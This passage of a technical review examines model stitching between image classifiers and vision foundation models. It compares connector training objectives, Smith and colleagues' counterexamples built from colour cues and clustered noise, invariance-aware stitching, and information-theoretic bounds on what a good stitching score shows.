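All of the similarity measures did badly at matching layers between separately trained vision transformers. The best, CKA, found the right layer about a third of the time. Direct matching scored by accuracy found it 11.9% of the time, barely above chance and hardly better than task-loss matching at 10%. So on transformers, direct matching is clearly better only on the check that it cannot fail. Requiring a measure to find the corresponding layer may also be wrong for transformers. Each block only adds to a shared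 residual stream, so neighbouring blocks may well be so alike that no measure should rank the exact counterpart highest.

The experiments also cover only image classifiers, most of them small. Balogh and Jelasity extended the task-loss result to ViT-Ti networks trained on ImageNet, where five epochs of connector training were enough to produce high scores between distant layers. On the same kind of network, direct matching gave very low scores between the later layers, and they can only hypothesize why. They note that a single bad case is enough to show that a method is unreliable, but that it is unclear how general the problem is. The full comparison, with around 40,000 connectors and 130 detectors, took more than a year and a half of computing time on a single graphics processor.

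An AUROC of 1 shows that the activations differ but not by how much, and the differences the detector picks up may be irrelevant to how the receiver works. The strongest evidence against task-loss matching is perfect detection together with the stitch between the last block and the first, because nobody expects those two blocks to represent a picture in the same way.

Balogh and Jelasity also evaluated direct matching on an existing benchmark for similarity measures. One of its tests gradually reduces the number of dimensions in a layer's activations and measures whether the similarity score falls with the accuracy of a linear probe. The other measures whether the score tracks differences in probe accuracy across the layers of many networks. Over three datasets and two architectures, direct matching scored by accuracy had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98, often the best of the five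 scores compared. These results support direct matching over structural measures such as CKA, but the benchmark did not include task-loss matching.

### Vision foundation models

The choice between task loss and matching activations looks different again with large pretrained models. Mai and colleagues used a two-layer perceptron to join DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two vision foundation models, which learn from huge collections of pictures and then serve as starting points for many tasks. The main test used satellite photographs of 62 kinds of place, with 14,260 pictures for training and 1,612 for testing.

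They compared three objectives. *Layer feature matching* is direct matching at the cut, and *task-loss training* is task-loss matching. The third, *final feature matching*, compares the two models at the receiver's last layer, before any classifier:

$$\min_{T} \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\big\lVert g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))) - g(x) \big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $g(x)$ stands for the features the intact receiver ends with. It needs no labels, but unlike direct matching it takes account of what the later layers do to an error.

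Small errors at the cut grow as they pass through the receiver's frozen blocks. Layer feature matching reduced the average distance at the cut to the order of 0.001, but the features at the end of the hybrid remained much further from the receiver's own, especially when the cut was early and many blocks followed it. Final feature matching greatly reduced the distance at the end and kept the distance at the cut about as small.

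The table gives the accuracy of hybrids with DINOv2 as sender and SigLIP2 as receiver. In the first two rows, the only part trained on labels was a linear classifier on the hybrid's final features. For comparison, such a classifier scored 46.7% on the intact DINOv2 and 53.5% on the intact SigLIP2.

| Training of the connector | Cut after block 2 | Block 10 | Block 18 | Block 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
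| Layer features only | 49.4% | 51.0% | 45.3% | 48.2% |
| Final features only | 51.4% | 56.1% | 55.7% | 54.7% |
| Task loss only | 25.1% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Layer features, then task loss | 33.1% | 59.3% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Final features, then task loss | 51.7% | 61.1% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

Task loss alone fails badly at the early cut. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the long path of the training signal, which starts from a single pooled summary of the image and must pass back through 22 frozen blocks to adjust a randomly initialised connector. The fourth row supports the view that the problem is optimisation, not compatibility. At block 2, a connector trained on layer features gave 49.4%, but continuing on the task loss lowered this to 33.1%, so training moved away from a better solution.

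At the later cuts, the task loss matters most, and the starting point changes the result by only a few points. Neither layer feature matching nor the task loss alone made these two models stitchable at every cut. Final feature matching followed by the task loss did, with the hybrid roughly matching the receiver at the earliest cut and beating it at the others.

The self-stitch controls show that much of the gain at late cuts comes from the connector adapting to satellite pictures. The rest may come from combining the two models. At block 22, the hybrid scored 71.8%, while the stronger control, the self-stitched DINOv2, scored 69.9%. Mai and colleagues found 419 pictures on which at least one of the hybrid and the two self-stitched models was right and at least one was wrong. The hybrid got 247 of them right, the self-stitched DINOv2 216 and the self-stitched SigLIP2 201. If the hybrid and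 the self-stitched DINOv2 were equally good, chance would produce a 31-picture lead about one time in twenty.

The gain also appeared on other data, which makes it more convincing. With DINOv2 as sender, cut after block 22, the hybrid beat both controls on photographs of animal species (92.8% against 91.2% for the better control) and on aircraft models (92.4% against 91.2%). With SigLIP2 as sender, however, the hybrid scored 91.0% on aircraft, slightly below the better control.

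The sender's quality seems to matter more than the receiver's. CLIP, an older model trained on captioned pictures, did worse on the satellite pictures than DINOv2. With CLIP as the sender and DINOv2 as the receiver, stitching at block 22 reached 64.0%, compared with 69.9% for DINOv2 stitched to itself. With DINOv2 as the sender and CLIP as the receiver, it reached 71.9%, compared with 60.7% for CLIP stitched to itself. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender discards information that no receiver can recover. At block 22, though, the receiver supplies only the last two blocks, so a good score there is weak evidence that the two models represent pictures alike.

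Mai and colleagues tested compatibility more directly by training the connector on 1.1 million general pictures, without labels, using final feature matching. They then tested the hybrid at block 22 on the satellite pictures with a linear classifier. With DINOv2 as sender, it scored 53.8%, against 54.7% when the connector had been trained on satellite pictures. In the other direction, the scores were 50.0% and 50.8%. Because the connector was trained on general pictures, its accuracy can't be explained by it having learned to sort satellite pictures.

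The proposed practical use is a *stitch tree*, in which several vision models share one model's early blocks and keep only their own late ones. In a multimodal language model that processes images with both CLIP and DINOv2, sharing 22 blocks added 4.3% to the computation needed to run one vision model and recovered on average 45% of the benefit of running both in full. Sharing 14 added 39% and recovered 84%. With 22 shared blocks, the share of the benefit recovered ranged from 12% to 83% depending on the benchmark measure.

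### Choosing an objective

Training the connector on the task loss is reasonable when the goal is a working hybrid, because unfamiliar activations do no harm if the answers are right. Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results by starting from the least-squares solution, while Mai and colleagues needed final feature matching when cutting at early layers. But as Balogh and Jelasity point out, such hybrids can succeed without similar representations.

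Direct matching is the better choice for finding out whether two layers represent their inputs alike, because it can succeed only by coming close to activations that the receiver itself produces. The remaining distance is worth recording along with the hybrid's accuracy. In ResNets, distance identified the right layer 92.5% of the time, against 66.4% for accuracy. Low accuracy after direct matching is much weaker evidence than high accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues saw accuracy collapse at cuts where task-loss matching worked, and an error too small to notice at the cut can grow in the frozen layers that follow.

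Task-loss matching is more useful for showing that two representations are *not* interchangeable. It gives the connector the most freedom, so a failure is stronger evidence, provided that training found the best connector available. Mai and colleagues' result at block 2 shows how easily training can fail to find it.

Final feature matching suits pretrained models that have no single task, and cuts with many layers after them. Different activations at the cut may lead to the same final features, so this method keeps some of the freedom that makes the task loss an unreliable measure of similarity. Athanasiadis and colleagues propose functional latent alignment, which would reduce that freedom by training the connector so that the hybrid also matches the receiver's activations in the layers between the cut and the end.

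## Stitching networks that rely on different information

A connector trained on labels can make a hybrid succeed by feeding the receiver activations that the receiver would never produce itself. Smith and colleagues tested whether a hybrid can also succeed when the sender and receiver have learned different cues, or when there is no sender. Two of them, Smith and Marcu (2024), had argued in an earlier workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, that networks can make the same predictions from very different information.

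The concern is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer. A network trained to recognise cows may learn to recognise pasture instead if most of its training pictures show cows in pastures. It will then fail on a cow on a beach, so anyone comparing it with a network that recognises the animal would want to know that the two differ.

### Digits on coloured backgrounds

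Smith and colleagues built four datasets by putting digits from MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, on coloured backgrounds. Each dataset encourages a network to rely on a particular cue.

| Dataset | Background | Digit in the picture | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Fixed by the digit (every 0 is on red, for example) | Yes | The digit, which the colour also gives away |
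| Digit | Random colour | Yes | The digit |
| Colour | One of ten colours | Yes, chosen at random | The colour |
| Colour-Only | One of ten colours | No | The colour |

They trained ResNet-18 networks on each dataset and stitched them with the usual 1×1 connector, trained on labels. They trained the connector only on Correlated pictures, as a researcher might when testing whether networks that solve that dataset are alike. The receiver was the Digit network, which can only have learned shape. They tried five cuts, from before the first group of residual blocks to just before the classifier. At each one, the hybrid was more accurate than the Digit network alone, whichever sender they used. By the usual interpretation, this means that a network that classifies by colour is fully compatible with one that classifies by shape.

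The table gives accuracies on Correlated pictures for the earliest cut, averaged over five initialisations.

| Network | Alone | As sender into Digit | As receiver from Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The Colour-Only network does badly on its own, presumably because it never saw a digit in training. This result contradicts the paper's statement that every network scores over 98% on Correlated pictures.

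The last row also counts against the idea that a negative penalty means the sender is better. Colour-Only layers improve the Digit network, and Digit layers improve the Colour-Only network, so each would have to be better than the other. The likely cause is that the connector adapts the receiver to the new pictures, as it did in Mai and colleagues' self-stitches. The Digit row supports this, since stitching the Digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. Requiring a good connector in both directions, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* does, would not distinguish the Colour and Digit networks either, because that pair passes in both directions.

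Smith and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the receiver by estimating the rank of its activations (roughly, the number of directions in which they vary appreciably) just after the connector. At the cuts before the second and third groups of blocks, the Digit and Correlated senders produced clearly different ranks, although both passed the stitching test. The researchers treat this as additional evidence that the two senders are not equivalent for the receiver, but acknowledge that equal ranks would not have shown that they were.

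These results don't prove that the hybrids used different information. Every Correlated picture contains a digit, and a network that classifies by colour may still encode the digit's shape in its activations. At the cut in the table, the sender supplies little more than one convolution, which would preserve most of the shape regardless of what the network had learned. Testing the hybrids on digits with random backgrounds would show which cue each one used.

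### Colours without digits, and noise without a sender

To rule out such leakage, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. The receivers were now networks trained on the original greyscale MNIST, with an accuracy of 99.0%, and the senders were Colour-Only networks. They trained and scored the connector on plain patches of colour, each colour standing for a digit (red for 0, for example). At every cut, the hybrid classified 100% of the patches correctly, even though the patches contained no information about digits' shapes that could have reached the receiver.

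With one greyscale receiver, an untrained sender with random layers matched the Colour-Only network, giving 100% accuracy at every cut. The greyscale network stitched to itself did the same. Ten flat colours are easy to tell apart after almost any processing, and a linear probe on untrained ResNet-18 layers separated them perfectly at every depth. A researcher who ran Bansal and colleagues' untrained-sender control would therefore have rejected the result. Smith and colleagues reply that Bansal and colleagues never made that control a condition for using stitching. They also think the untrained sender's success supports their own view that the connector and receiver together form "a complex but fixed probe" for whatever the sender separates.

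They then replaced the sender with synthetic activations. For each of the ten classes, they drew a random vector with the same shape as the activations at the cut, for example 64 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, and added random noise to it to make 6,000 training examples. These *clustered noise* activations reached full compatibility when stitched into the Digit receiver.

Accuracy depended on how tight the noise clusters were. The standard spread was 0.1. An MNIST receiver whose own accuracy was 98% scored 99.7% on noise with a spread of 0.5, 97.3% at 0.9 and 96.0% at 1.0. Changing the spread can therefore make the stitching penalty for random numbers negative, zero or positive. Results with VGG19, a plain convolutional network, were less consistent. The Digit and Correlated receivers scored well on the noise, but results for receivers trained on colour varied widely, and repeated attempts with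 the worst case gave accuracies from 40% to 80%.

### Why tight clusters can go anywhere

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the representations are well clustered, whatever the clusters are based on. A short derivation shows why clustering can be enough.

Suppose that the sender's activations fall into $K$ clusters, one per class, with centres $c_1, \dots, c_K$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. For each class $k$, choose any target $t_k$ in the receiver's activation space that the receiver's later layers assign to that class. We want an affine connector, with matrix $A$ and constant vector $b$, such that

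$$A c_k + b = t_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Write the centres side by side as the columns of a matrix and put a 1 under each, which gives a matrix $C$ with $d+1$ rows and $K$ columns. Let $R$ be the matrix whose columns are the targets. The condition becomes $[A \;\; b]\,C = R$. If the centres are affinely independent, which for three points means that they don't lie on one line, then the columns of $C$ are linearly independent. In that case $C$ has a left inverse $C^{+}$ with $C^{+}C = I$, and we can set

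$$[A \;\; b] = R\,C^{+}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad [A \;\; b]\,C = R\,C^{+}C = R.$$

Every centre lands exactly on its target. The targets were arbitrary, and the formula doesn't depend on what the clusters represent. An activation offset from its centre by $e$ lands at $t_k + Ae$, so the receiver also classifies it correctly as long as $Ae$ doesn't move it out of the region for class $k$. This condition fails for wide clusters, and the rising noise in the MNIST experiment has the same effect.

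Take three colours in two dimensions. A colour network puts red pictures around $(0, 0)$, green ones around $(4, 0)$ and blue ones around $(0, 2)$. A digit network's later layers recognise a 0 near $(1, 1)$, a 1 near $(1, 5)$ and a 2 near $(5, 3)$. The connector

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends red to $(1, 1)$, green to $(1, 5)$ and blue to $(5, 3)$. A slightly unusual red picture at $(0.2, -0.1)$ lands at $(0.8, 1.1)$, still close to the place for 0. The hybrid now reads red as 0, green as 1 and blue as 2, and would score 100% on labels that use this code. If we prefer to read red as 1, green as 2 and blue as 0, another connector does it equally well:

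$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All six ways of pairing the colours with the digits are available.

An affine connector can send $K$ class centres to any chosen targets only if the centres are affinely independent, which requires $K \le d + 1$ in a $d$-dimensional space. For example, if four centres form a square, its diagonals share a midpoint. Affine maps preserve midpoints, so no connector can send the corners to four targets whose diagonals don't also share one. Ten classes in hundreds of channels are well within the bound, as are ImageNet's 1,000 classes in the 2,048 features that ResNet-50 has before its classifier.

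McNeely-White and colleagues' proof covered only the last layer. The argument here applies to any cut where one affine map acts on the whole activation vector, however many nonlinear layers follow. A 1×1 connector in the middle of a convolutional network can't freely control each class's whole activation grid, so the argument doesn't apply there, and the receiver's remaining layers have to do part of the classification.

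The targets can even be genuine activations, such as the receiver's own response to a typical 0. A detector of out-of-distribution activations, like those Balogh and Jelasity trained, would then detect little. So activations that look typical for the receiver don't guarantee that the sender encodes the same information.

### Photographs, birdsong and noise in ImageNet networks

Coloured digits are an easy case, so Smith and colleagues moved to ResNet-50 networks and harder data. They paired an ordinary ImageNet network with one trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset in which local texture no longer predicts the class. Earlier work had found that ordinary ImageNet networks tend to rely on texture, and the stylised pictures force a network to use shape. They also paired an ImageNet network with one that recognises ten birds by their songs, using spectrograms (pictures of the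 sound's frequencies over time). Finally, they made clustered noise for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The connector was trained and scored on the sender's data. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except for the Stylized receiver, whose baseline is its accuracy on ordinary photographs (60.2%) because that is higher than its accuracy on stylised ones (56.2%). The table gives top-1 accuracy at six cuts, from the earliest to the one just before the classifier.

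| Sender → receiver | Baseline | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | Cut 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 60.2% | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 76.1% | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) → birdsong | 78.0% | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 76.1% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

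In the noise experiment, stitching fails at the first two cuts, although 4% accuracy is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing. From the third cut on, the ImageNet network sorts random vectors into 1,000 classes far better than it sorts photographs. Smith and colleagues found the same with a second set of ImageNet weights. They trained each connector for only 20 epochs, without tuning, and suggest that longer training might make stitching work at the early cuts. The grids there are also larger, and they have fewer channels, which leaves a 1×1 connector with fewer weights to adjust.

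The birdsong result is weaker than it seems. The wording is ambiguous in one place about which network sends and which receives, but the results table lists the ImageNet network as the sender and the birdsong network as the receiver. The birdsong network's later layers therefore classify photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Judged by its top guess, the hybrid beats the baseline only at the last cut, where the receiver contributes just a linear classifier. McNeely-White and colleagues' proof applies there, so the result provides little information about the two networks. At the first three cuts, the hybrid is right 15% to 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Judged by whether the right class is among its top five guesses, the hybrid also beats the baseline at the fifth cut, but random guessing would meet that standard half the time.

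Stitching the Stylized network into the ImageNet network fails at every cut. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the sender, which classifies only 56% of stylised pictures correctly on its own and so probably separates the classes poorly. They also note that the result depends heavily on the baseline. The hybrid would pass at every cut if it only had to beat the intact ImageNet network's accuracy on stylised pictures, which is 7.2%. In the opposite direction, the hybrid's accuracy rises steadily towards the ImageNet network's own 76.1% as the cut moves later, as we would expect if the late connectors mostly pass on the sender's answers.

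### Shifted labels and borrowed decoders

Smith and colleagues trained a network on greyscale MNIST, cut it, and stitched it to itself with a connector trained on labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 0 counted as a 1 and a 9 as a 0. A connector that only aligned the two halves would copy the activations unchanged, and the hybrid would get at most about 1% of the shifted labels right, because the network classifies 99% of digits correctly. At the later cuts, the trained connector made the hybrid about as accurate on the shifted labels as the network is on the true ones. At early cuts, the greyscale network always lost some accuracy, but a Colour-Only network sometimes lost none, even when cut before the first block.

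The untrained-sender control does not account for this result. A linear probe got only 82.9% from the last features of an untrained ResNet-18 on greyscale digits, so a sender with random weights should score well below the trained one at the same cut. The experiment shows that a connector can score highly without matching corresponding classes, as the three-colour example shows in theory. It does not show stitching wrongly judging two networks similar, because the sender and receiver are the same network.

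Smith and colleagues also stitched autoencoders, networks whose encoder compresses a picture into a short code (here 128 numbers) and whose decoder rebuilds the picture from it. They joined an encoder trained on Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing, to a decoder trained on MNIST digits. One way of training the connector paired classes arbitrarily, such as bags with 0s, and trained the stitched network to turn a picture from one class into a picture from its paired class. Another ignored classes, paired clothing codes with digit codes one to one so that the total distance between them was small, and trained the connector to reduce that distance. Both produced digit-like pictures from clothes, and pairing the codes gave clearer ones. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs also gave digit-like pictures. This is the weakest evidence in the paper, because the researchers judged the pictures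 only by eye, and a decoder trained only on digits may well draw something digit-like from any code in the region where digit codes lie.

### How far the counterexamples reach

In the original protocol, the connector trains on the task that the receiver already performs. Most of the more surprising stitches don't follow this protocol. For the colour patches, the noise and the photographs sent to the birdsong network, the connector trained on the sender's data, while the baseline came from the receiver's data. The 100% accuracy on ten flat colours and the 99.0% on handwritten digits come from tasks of different difficulty, and the difference between them isn't a stitching penalty in Bansal and colleagues' sense. A defender of stitching can fairly say that nobody had proposed measuring similarity this way.

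Smith and colleagues say they had to depart from the protocol to exclude leakage. Their first experiment keeps to the protocol by training the connector on Correlated pictures, a task that both the Colour and the Digit networks solve. The hybrids pass at every cut, but leakage could explain this result. No single test both keeps to the protocol and rules out leakage, but the derivation largely explains how hybrids could pass at deep cuts without it. A Colour network's late activations should cluster by colour, and each colour goes with one digit in the Correlated pictures, so an affine map can send each colour to the place of its digit. At early cuts, where the sender has hardly processed the picture, leakage is the more natural explanation.

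Making the connector simpler did not restore the distinction. Smith and colleagues stitched a colour network into a digit network and penalised the absolute size of the connector's weights, which favours sparse connectors. With a mild penalty, accuracy was at least 99.9% at all six cuts. A penalty ten times stronger lowered accuracy to about 60% and 66% at two cuts, but it also hurt the colour network stitched to itself. A simplicity constraint ought to favour a network's own layers, yet the self-stitched network did worse than the colour-to-digit hybrid at four of the six cuts.

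The results therefore undermine the inference that two networks use the same patterns in their inputs if stitching them gives a low penalty. Bansal and colleagues rely on that inference in their "Anna Karenina" claim when they treat the remaining differences between networks as superficial. The counterexamples don't show that networks trained in the ordinary way on the same photographs rely on different cues. Smith and colleagues accept that networks may converge on a shared account of the world, but say that functional alignment can't establish that they do.

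### Matching the receiver's later layers

One response is to keep stitching but take the labels away from the connector. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, train it to imitate the receiver at the cut and at every later layer up to the last one before the output. Let the receiver have $m$ layers, and let $h_l(x)$ be the hybrid's activation at the receiver's layer $l$, so that $h_j(x) = T(f_{\le i}(x))$ is the connector's own output. The objective is

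$$\min_{T} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\sum_{l=j}^{m-1} w_l\, \frac{\lVert h_l(x) - g_{\le l}(x)\rVert}{\lVert g_{\le l}(x)\rVert}\right].$$

The weights $w_l$ are nonnegative, add up to 1, and are equal by default. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activations keeps layers with large activations from dominating the sum. Keeping only the term at the cut gives direct matching, apart from the scaling, and keeping only the last term gives something close to Mai and colleagues' final feature matching. Athanasiadis and colleagues left the class scores out of the sum to keep the connector from exploiting quirks in the receiver's decision boundary.

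They compared this objective with task-loss matching and direct matching, mostly on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet classes at low resolution. They fitted direct matching on the full training set because they thought Balogh and Jelasity had put it at an unfair disadvantage by fitting it on 100 images.

One test used adversarial pictures. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were about 94% accurate on unaltered pictures but had no robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on adversarial pictures. The robust networks were about 85% accurate on unaltered pictures and had about 41% robust accuracy. When two ordinary networks were stitched together and the connector was trained only on adversarial pictures, task-loss matching gave the hybrid some robust accuracy but reduced its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The robust accuracy must have come from the connector, because neither network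 had any. Functional latent alignment and direct matching produced robust accuracy only if at least one of the two networks was robust.

Another test added shortcuts that neither network had seen. Each class got its own four-by-four-pixel marker, either a coloured square or a patch of random noise in a set position. When the connector was trained on marked images, the task-trained hybrids came to rely on the markers and did worse on clean images. Hybrids trained with matching objectives were generally less affected, but when the deeper layers of ImageNet networks fed CIFAR-10 networks, even those trained with functional latent alignment used the markers whose position identified the class.

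Athanasiadis and colleagues also stitched layers at different depths, and they disagree with Balogh and Jelasity about what the result means. With task-loss matching, late layers can feed early ones but not the reverse, and Balogh and Jelasity had counted this against the method. Functional latent alignment shows the same asymmetry without using labels, so Athanasiadis and colleagues conclude that it is a real property of the networks. But the asymmetry grew as they included matching terms from deeper layers. Balogh and Jelasity's suspicion could therefore still be right, because the connector can accept a worse fit at the cut to improve the fit at the deeper layers.

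Matching the later layers also doesn't solve the original coloured-digit problem. In the Correlated pictures, every red background comes with a 0. A connector that sends the colour network's red cluster to the digit network's average activation for 0s will therefore match the receiver well at every later layer too, except for variation among the 0s, such as their slant. If each colour always appears with the same digit in the connector's training data, no objective computed on that data can distinguish colour from shape.

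### Pictures that the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues address this problem in the revised and retitled version of the preprint, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They attribute Smith and colleagues' counterexamples to the fact that standard stitching does not detect invariances, which are changes to an input that do not change its representation. A colour network is invariant to the digit, and a shape network is invariant to the background.

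Their remedy is the test that they also applied to robust and ordinary networks. The connector trains on artificial pictures $x'$ that the sender can barely tell from real ones $x$:

$$\frac{\lVert f_{\le i}(x') - f_{\le i}(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_{\le i}(x)\rVert} \le \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. Suppose for simplicity that the match is perfect and that the connector learns its task exactly. Training on the artificial picture, with the receiver's response as the target, then gives $T(f_{\le i}(x')) = g_{\le j}(x')$. When the real picture arrives, the sender's activation is the same, so the connector's output is the same as well, and its error is

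$$\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\rVert = \lVert g_{\le j}(x') - g_{\le j}(x)\rVert.$$

The error measures how differently the receiver responds to two pictures that the sender treats as the same. If the sender relies on colour and the original picture is a red 0, the artificial picture should be red but need not contain a 0. A receiver that relies on shape responds to the two quite differently, so the stitch fails, as it should. Training on ordinary labels can't bring out this difference, because the artificial picture is given the original's label. In their experiments, connectors trained on labels behaved much as they do in standard stitching, even on the artificial pictures.

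The revised paper also changes the score. Instead of accuracy, it compares the hybrid's class probabilities $h(x)$ with the intact receiver's, $g(x)$, picture by picture:

$$\frac{g(x)^\top h(x)}{\max\big(g(x)^\top g(x),\; h(x)^\top h(x)\big)}.$$

This measure is 1 if the receiver and the hybrid give identical probabilities. If the receiver gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and the hybrid gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the measure is about 0.22. A hybrid can no longer score well by correctly classifying inputs that the receiver gets wrong.

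Athanasiadis and colleagues tested ResNet-18, VGG-16 and two sizes of vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class part of ImageNet. For networks trained to rely on different information, standard stitching generally gave agreement between that of the two intact networks. Agreement fell much more sharply with the invariance-aware version, which also largely stopped connectors from exploiting planted markers. Unlike standard stitching, the invariance-aware version showed that pairs of robust networks agree more than any other pairing, in line with Jones and colleagues' argument that robust networks converge.

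The choice of objective mattered less consistently than the preprint had suggested. On the artificial pictures, functional latent alignment and direct matching resisted the markers about equally well in most architectures, and direct matching was clearly better on the small vision transformer. Training on the receiver's class probabilities worked best for comparing robust and ordinary versions of that transformer. But it failed a basic check on the larger transformer, where it couldn't find the trivial connector between a network and itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that there is no ground truth for functional similarity to judge these methods against, and that all their evidence comes from image classifiers.

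Making the artificial pictures takes so much computation that Athanasiadis and colleagues gave up the usual random flips and crops when training on them. On ImageNet, the label-based version of their sanity check showed that the artificial pictures differed noticeably in meaning from the originals. At early cuts, the sender has discarded almost no information, so the artificial pictures are nearly copies of the real ones. Invariance-aware stitching then reduces to direct or task-based stitching on ordinary data.

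## What a stitching score says about information

A good stitching score guarantees that the sender's representation contains at least a certain number of bits of information about the label. It doesn't show that the two networks have learned the same thing, because a colour network and clusters of random numbers can both pass a stitching test with a receiver that learned only shapes.

### A guarantee in bits

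For a picture drawn at random, let $Y$ be the label and $Z_1$ the sender's activation at the cut. The entropy $H(Y)$ is our uncertainty about the label before we see anything. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z_1)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know $Z_1$. Their difference is the mutual information $I(Y; Z_1)$, which is the amount of label information in the sender's representation.

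We can't compute $H(Y \mid Z_1)$ directly, because it depends on the true probabilities $p(y \mid z_1)$, which nobody knows. But the stitched model gives its own probabilities $q(y \mid z_1)$, and its expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y \mid Z_1)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(Y \mid Z_1)\big]}_{H(Y \mid Z_1)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid Z_1)}{q(Y \mid Z_1)}\right]}_{\ge 0}.$$

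The last term is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the hybrid's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The cross-entropy, CE for short, is therefore at least $H(Y \mid Z_1)$, and

$$I(Y; Z_1) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z_1) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \mathrm{CE}.$$

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derives this bound for probes on language models. The bound also holds for stitched models, because the connector and the receiver get information about each picture only through $Z_1$.

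A label drawn from ten equally common classes carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. If the hybrid's cross-entropy is 0.30 bits, the sender's representation contains at least $3.32 - 0.30 = 3.02$ bits about the label. Most software reports cross-entropy in nats, and a loss of 0.30 nats is 0.43 bits, which guarantees only 2.89 bits. The loss must be measured on pictures that the connector did not train on, since a connector can memorise the labels of its training set.

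Many stitching papers report only accuracy. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show that accuracy determines cross-entropy only loosely. A wrong answer costs more than one bit, but a right answer among ten classes can cost anything from 0 to 3.32 bits, depending on the model's confidence. A hybrid that is right 90% of the time could therefore have a cross-entropy near 0.1 bits, or one above 3.32 bits, which would guarantee nothing. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a guarantee from accuracy alone. With error rate $e$ and $K$ classes,

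$$H(Y \mid Z_1) \le -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) + e \log_2(K-1).$$

For $e = 0.1$ and $K = 10$ the right-hand side is 0.79, so 90% accuracy guarantees at least 2.53 bits of information, even if the hybrid's confidence is poorly calibrated.

### The same bits from different features

The derivation uses only the joint distribution of the label and the activation, not the picture. In pictures like Smith and colleagues' Correlated ones, where each colour always goes with one digit, a sender that keeps only the colour or only the shape has the full 3.32 bits about the label. On pictures with random backgrounds, the colour sender has zero bits about the digit, while the shape sender still has 3.32. The random vectors that Smith and colleagues sorted into 1,000 ImageNet classes had all $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits about the class the researchers had drawn them for, although no photograph was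 involved.

The guarantee also covers very little of what a representation may contain. A CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits of pixel values, and a stitching test on its ten classes can account for at most 3.32 bits. Two senders' representations could therefore contain the same information about the class but different information about the rest of the image.

Stitching on a finer task is a stronger test of similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that if two representations are functionally similar on a task, they are also similar on any coarser task whose labels follow from the original ones. The finest task is reconstructing the input itself, and similarity on it implies similarity on every task whose labels follow from the input. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 larger ones, similarity on the 20 larger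 classes was at least as high as on the original 100, apart from rare violations among very similar pairs that the paper attributes to noise in training. A stitch that works for telling animals from vehicles is therefore weak evidence that the representations are similar for telling dog breeds apart.

### Perfect stitches and Markov blankets

The same paper uses conditional information to define functional similarity. Let $Z_2$ be the receiver's own activation at the cut. $Z_1$ is a *Markov blanket* between $Z_2$ and $Y$ if

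$$I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = 0,$$

which means that once we know $Z_1$, learning $Z_2$ tells us nothing more about the label. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if each is a Markov blanket for the other, so that the conditional information is zero in both directions.

One of the paper's propositions connects this definition to stitching. It assumes that the receiver's later layers extract all the label information in $Z_2$ and that the connector can be any function. Under these assumptions, $Z_1$ is a Markov blanket if and only if some connector lets the hybrid match the intact receiver's cross-entropy.

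Half of this is right, as a simple construction shows. Suppose that for each sender activation, the connector picks a receiver activation at random from those that occur with it in the data. If $Z_1$ is a Markov blanket, these substitutes have the same joint distribution with the labels as the genuine activations do, so the loss is the same. A connector that always picks the best substitute does at least as well.

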